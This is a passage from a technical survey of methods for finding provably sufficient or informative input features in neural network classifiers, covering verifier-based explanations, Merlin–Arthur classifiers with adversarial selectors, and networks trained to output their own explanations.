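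De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared these strategies with their own method, FaVeX, using the same verifier for all three. FaVeX reuses the case splits from earlier queries. It also starts each search for a changed prediction from the most promising input in the previous search and varies only the newly freed pixels. The times below are averages over 100 images.

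| Neurons with ReLU | Images | VeriX strategy | VeriX+ strategy | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | handwritten digits | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | traffic signs | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | handwritten digits | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | traffic signs | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | small photographs | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

These networks are tiny, yet the older strategies took minutes per image. For the digits, the resulting sets contained 71 to 83 of the 784 pixels on average.

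De Palma and colleagues also tried FaVeX on networks with about 24,600 and 230,000 ReLU neurons, trained to resist small changes to the input. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, computing a standard sufficient set took about 45 minutes per digit on the smaller network. On the larger one, it took four hours per digit and seven hours per photograph. In these runs, the verifier never found an input change that altered the prediction. Every pixel in the final sets was there because a query had run out of time, so the sets were sufficient, but it was unknown whether any of their pixels were necessary. For digits on the larger network, the sets averaged 452 pixels, more than half the image.

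They therefore propose a different kind of explanation that sorts pixels into three groups. The first contains pixels that the verifier proved can vary without changing the prediction. The second contains pixels for which it found a changed prediction once they were free to vary, and the third contains those on which it ran out of time. These unresolved pixels are also free to vary in later queries, which makes changed predictions easier to find. With this method, each photograph took under two hours instead of seven. On average, 467 pixels per photograph led to a changed prediction and 266 remained unresolved.

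This gives more information, but a pixel that leads to a changed prediction isn't always necessary. In an example with nine input features, the standard procedure proved that the eighth could vary without changing the prediction while the unresolved seventh stayed fixed. When the seventh could vary too, the verifier found a changed prediction and put the eighth in the explanation. The results for the largest network also come from only three images per dataset.

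### Simplifying the network or relaxing the proof

Another way to save time is to verify a smaller network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge neurons that behave similarly and replace the network's exact outputs with ranges wide enough to cover the error. Any set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. If a set fails, they run the original network on the input that caused the failure. If the original prediction doesn't change, merging caused the failure, so they split some of the merged neurons and repeat the test.

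The final set is the same as the deletion procedure would find on the original network. Merging cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for small photographs, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds on digits, the sets averaged 204 pixels with merging and 409 without.

They also tested two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which estimate sufficiency from samples. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its sets were sufficient for only 25% of digits and 3% of photographs. SIS did no better. The comparison is somewhat unfair because both methods aim only for sets that are nearly sufficient, but it shows that sets that pass a sampling test are often not provably sufficient.

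FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many pixels at once without choosing an order. It calculates a linear upper bound on how far each rival class could overtake the predicted one. The predicted class has a guaranteed lead over each rival at the original image, and varying a pixel can reduce that lead by at most a certain amount. If the chosen pixels' maximum reductions add up to no more than the lead for every rival class, all of those pixels can vary together. Choosing as many pixels as possible within these limits is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker packs as many items as a weight limit allows.

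With this method, Boumazouza and colleagues produced what they describe as the first formal explanations based on such bounds for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on small photographs. Exact methods are intractable for such networks. The resulting sets of pixels are guaranteed to be sufficient within the chosen distance, but loose bounds can make them larger than necessary. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore also look for pixels that are provably necessary and use them to limit how far a set can be from minimal.

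*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) extracts a condition from a single proof that the prediction holds, instead of testing pixels separately. VeriX needs 100 queries for an image of 10 by 10 pixels and 2,500 for one of 50 by 50, whereas this method needs one query for either. The condition may combine many pixels in one inequality, which is harder to read than a list of pixels.

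### A heuristic that works on larger networks

The rate-distortion method of Macdonald and colleagues searches for pixel weights that keep both the distortion and the total weight low, but it provides no proofs. The distortion is hard to calculate because it is an average over a huge number of random images.

Macdonald and colleagues avoid sampling by passing the mean and variance of the activations through the network instead of individual images. They treat each neuron's input as normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After the ReLU, the average is

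E[ρ(z)] = σ f(μ/σ) + μ F(μ/σ),

where f is the density of the standard normal distribution and F is its cumulative distribution function. For a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives about 0.4. The true distribution after a ReLU is not normal, because all the negative values have become 0. The method nevertheless treats the next layer's inputs as normal again, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

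They then use gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps as long as the total keeps falling. It may stop at a solution that small changes cannot improve, even though a much better one exists. There is therefore no guarantee that the final weights give a low distortion or a set close to the smallest.

In return, the method can handle networks such as VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier that reached 93.5% accuracy on photographs in ten classes. Macdonald and colleagues compared it with established methods by starting with random images and restoring the original pixels in order of relevance. On these photographs, it had an advantage only for the first pixels restored, and other methods did better once many were back. The test can rank heuristics, but it cannot show how close the best one comes to the smallest relevant set, because nobody knows that set for any of these photographs.

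## Training a classifier so that its relevant inputs can be checked

Finding the smallest relevant set for a trained network is intractable in the worst case. Researchers can instead train a new classifier that produces a small set of input features with every prediction, and then test on fresh data how informative those sets are. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compares this with ordinary training, where researchers cannot guarantee in advance that a classifier will be accurate but can measure its accuracy afterwards.

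### How a selector can pass on the answer

The simplest design has two networks. A selector reads the whole input and picks a few of its features, and a classifier predicts the class from those features alone. Training rewards the pair for correct predictions and small selections. Tao Lei and colleagues used this design for text in 2016. If the predictions are accurate, the selected features seem to be the ones that matter.

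But the selector can reveal the class through its choice of features. Suppose every image has 3 by 3 pixels and shows a black bar on a white background. The bar fills the middle column or the middle row equally often. The selector shows the classifier only the top-left corner if the bar is vertical and only the top-right corner if it is horizontal. The classifier learns to answer "vertical" for the first corner and "horizontal" for the second, and it is always right. Both corners are white in every image, so their colour gives no information about the class. The selector does all the classifying, and the pixel it selects doesn't show how it distinguishes vertical bars from horizontal ones.

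Trained networks do this too. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) used a method called L2X to train a selector that showed its classifier one pixel of a handwritten digit. The pair reached 96.0% accuracy. Because one pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, the classifier must have relied on the pixel's position. The paper also proves that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many input features as classes, the selector never needs to select more than one feature for the pair to get the best score.

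In text, the selector can use punctuation as a code, for example by selecting full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reports that one such selector explained a negative beer review with the fragments ". looks", "no" and "no".

The selector can also leave out input features that determine which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. The selector can omit the troponin result because the classifier can infer from the selection of the heart scan that troponin was abnormal.

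One remedy is to judge the selections with a separate classifier trained on random selections, which cannot learn the selector's code. For the bar images, this classifier would give each class a probability of 50% when shown a white corner. Yu and colleagues instead add a third network, trained to predict the class from the unselected features, and penalise the selector when that network succeeds. The corner code would fail this test because the unselected pixels still show the bar.

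### A second selector that tries to mislead

Merlin–Arthur classifiers use an opponent of a different kind. The name comes from a type of proof in complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier. Wäldchen and colleagues use three parts:

- Merlin selects input features that should lead to the correct class.
- Morgana selects features from the same input that should lead to a wrong class.
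- Arthur, the classifier, receives one selection without knowing who made it, and answers with a class or "Don't know".

Completeness is the share of inputs for which Arthur gives the correct class after seeing Merlin's selection. Soundness is the share for which Arthur does not give a wrong class after seeing Morgana's selection, so "Don't know" counts as a success. Both figures are for the class that does worse.

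The corner code has a completeness of 100% and a soundness of 0%. When the bar is vertical, Morgana shows the top-right corner, and Arthur answers "horizontal". Training therefore teaches Arthur to answer "Don't know" when he sees a white corner, which makes white corners useless to Merlin. Merlin can still show the middle pixel of the top row, which is black only if the bar is vertical, or the middle pixel of the left column, which is black only if it is horizontal. Morgana cannot fake either pixel, because she can only reveal pixels as they are.

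### How informative the selections must be

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. For each image, some set of images has the same values at the pixels Merlin selected, and the precision is the share of that set that belongs to the same class as the original image, averaged over all original images. It resembles the probability used for δ-relevant sets, but it refers to the true classes of real images instead of a network's output on random ones. White corners have a precision of 0.5, and the black pixels that replace them have a precision of 1.

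For most data nobody can measure precision directly, because a selection large enough to be informative rarely occurs in two images. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower bound for two classes that relies mainly on completeness and soundness:

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s/B), with r = κ/α.

Here ε_c is 1 minus the completeness, ε_s is 1 minus the soundness, and B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The number α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's, on inputs that contain something Merlin could use. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, depends on the data. For the corner code, κ, α and B are all 1, and the bound is 1 − 0 − 1/2 = 0.5, which is the true precision.

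If the classes are equally common, a bound p on the precision also implies that the selections carry on average at least 1 − H(p) of the possible 1 bit of information about the class, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The table assumes equally common classes and a Morgana as successful as Merlin.

| Completeness and soundness | κ | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|
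| 90% each | 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 99% each | 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |
| 99% each | 6 | 0.93 | 0.64 bits |
| 99% each | 100 | 0.49 | none |

### Fish, fruit and the weak point of the bound

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with a collection of 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six different fruits. The second class has six pictures that each show a single fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers with the matching class. This works for every picture except the two with six objects, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86%.

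Yet no selection carries any information about the class, because each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class. The precision is therefore 0.5. Morgana can rarely exploit this, because the misleading fish are all in one picture. In this collection κ is 6, and the bound gives a precision of at least 0.36, which is correct but weak. Assuming that κ is 1 would give a bound of 0.71, which is higher than the actual precision. The remedy of Yu and colleagues also fails here, because once the selector has removed the only fish from a picture, the third network has nothing left to use.

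Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. κ cannot exceed the number of possible selections in one input. For rectangles of a fixed size, that number is roughly the number of pixels, but for arbitrary sets of pixels it grows exponentially. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even if a dataset contains features like the fish and fruit, they would be too hard for Merlin to find.

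Morgana's strength is less of a problem for small tables. A table with 14 columns has only 3,432 sets of seven columns, so a computer can try them all, which makes Morgana perfect. Low error rates then guarantee that Merlin's selections completely determine the class on nearly all of the data. In the fish and fruit collection, his selections do this for the 12 uncrowded pictures.

### Tests on census data and digits

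Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the method exposes a classifier that hides discrimination. They used census data to train classifiers that accepted only men, allowed Merlin to show one column of the table, and penalised him for showing the column "sex". When there was no training against Morgana, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so Arthur could infer a person's sex from which column Merlin showed, as in the corner code.

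When the researchers trained Arthur to a soundness of at least 90%, the trick stopped working. With a moderate penalty, Merlin still showed "sex". With a heavier penalty, Merlin hid it, but accuracy fell to 0.45, close to chance, so the classifier no longer discriminated effectively. The researchers had removed the columns for marital status and family relationship. These are correlated with sex, so Merlin could use them to communicate it when they were included.

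They also trained classifiers to tell a handwritten 2 from a 4 and a 6 from a 9. Small selections recur in these simple images, so the researchers could estimate the precision directly. One selection from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16, all 2s. The calculated bound was always below the estimated precision, which supports the assumption that κ and α did little harm. The bound was close to the estimate for large selections but much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes.

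### What the guarantee covers

If the assumptions hold, the selected input features carry information about the class. When the classifier is in use, Arthur sees only the features Merlin selects, so the other features can affect the prediction only by influencing Merlin's selection.

The guarantee does not answer the causal and rule questions. Arthur is still a neural network, and a list of pixels doesn't show how Arthur combines them. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish real signs of a class from accidental ones. If a source tag appears only on photographs of horses, it is a perfect selection for the class "horse", and Morgana cannot add it to a photograph of a car. A person checking the classifier would at least see the tag in the selection.

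The method also cannot explain an existing model's decisions. A bank that has refused a loan using an ordinary network would have to replace that network. It could instead train Arthur to predict the old network's decisions, but the selections would show only which input features are informative about those decisions. These could include a postcode that the old network ignored.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that authorities could require commercial classifiers, such as those used in hiring, to have high completeness and soundness. An auditor would test soundness with their own Morgana. This works only if the auditor's Morgana is about as powerful as the company's Merlin, because a weak Morgana would make almost any classifier look sound.

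### Larger images and language models

Larger images are difficult because Merlin and Morgana have opposing effects on Arthur during training, which makes it unstable. In *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, Turan describes this instability as an open problem. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of it by selecting concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image, to score each image for a fixed list of concepts. Merlin then shows Arthur 32 of the scores.

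| Classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin–Arthur with pixels | 15.3% | 35.1% |
| Merlin–Arthur with concepts | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 81.5% | 76.0% |

With concepts, soundness was above 99.9% on both collections, but the explanation then starts from CLIP's scores and doesn't show which pixels produced them. Turan and colleagues state that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they use the bound to motivate the method but did not measure it.

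Their tests on computer-generated scenes confirm that the classifier can still rely on shortcuts. In the training images, irrelevant details such as grey cubes appeared with particular classes. Accuracy fell by 5 to 6 percentage points on test images without this pattern. When 1% of the training images also lacked the pattern, the drop shrank to between 2 and 4 points.

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models with 1 to 4 billion weights that answer questions from retrieved documents. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the text, and Arthur learns to decline when the remaining text doesn't support an answer. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the smallest model reached 80% accuracy and 26% soundness with ordinary training, and 83% accuracy and 90% soundness with Merlin–Arthur training. But on another set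 of questions, Merlin–Arthur training lowered one model's soundness from 92% to 85%.

Deiseroth and colleagues calculate at least 0.29 bits of guaranteed information for every model and dataset, counting only questions that the model answers correctly from the full text. But their formula leaves out κ and α, and the fish and fruit example shows how misleading this omission can be. Their Merlin and Morgana also test the effect of hiding each piece of text separately, so both can miss pieces that matter only in combination.

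### Networks that output their own sufficient sets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a single network to give both a prediction and a sufficient set. The second output is a number between 0 and 1 for each input feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the set. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with the features outside the set altered. Training minimises

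prediction error + λ × (change in the prediction after the alteration) + ξ × (size of the set),

where λ and ξ control the balance. The alteration can be a fixed replacement, random values, or an attack that searches for small changes that overturn the prediction.

The table compares networks trained against such attacks with two methods that search for sets in ordinary networks. A set passes if an attack on the other pixels does not change the prediction.

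| Images | Method | Share of pixels in the set | Sets that pass | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | trained-in sets | 1.4% | 99.3% | about 10⁻⁶ s |
| | SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 4.3 s |
| | Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 | trained-in sets | 13.0% | 90.4% | about 10⁻⁵ s |
| | SIS | 0.9% | 84.6% | 195 s |
| | Anchors | 20.9% | 86.5% | 0.8 s |
| ImageNet | trained-in sets | 0.5% | 80.9% | about 10⁻⁴ s |
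| | SIS | 0.2% | 77.3% | 262 s |
| | Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 s |

The method saves a great deal of time, although training takes at least twice as much computation. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on digits but fell by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on ImageNet. On two text tasks, it fell by less than one point. In those tasks, the sets of relevant words contained 29% to 54% of the text, and 95% to 98% of the sets passed tests that replaced the other words.

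Passing an attack is weaker evidence than a proof from a verifier, because a stronger attack might succeed. The attacks also change each pixel only slightly, so most of the picture stays visible and a small set is less impressive than it sounds. Replacing the pixels outside the set with random values is a harder test, yet for digits the sets shrank to 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and 99.1% of the sets passed.

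Five pixels surrounded by noise are surprisingly few for recognising a digit. The training objective does not prevent the network from using a code, such as treating five particular black pixels near the edge as a sign for "7". These pixels would be sufficient for this network and would pass the test, but they would carry no information about the digit. Bassan and colleagues' method does not include a Morgana that could exploit the code.

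For some simpler architectures, researchers can prove after training that a set of features is sufficient for a prediction. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) does this for neural additive models, which process each input feature separately and add up the results. It looks for minimal sufficient sets, which guarantee the prediction under any change to the other features within a chosen distance. But like a single neuron, a neural additive model with a threshold at the end cannot compute XOR.
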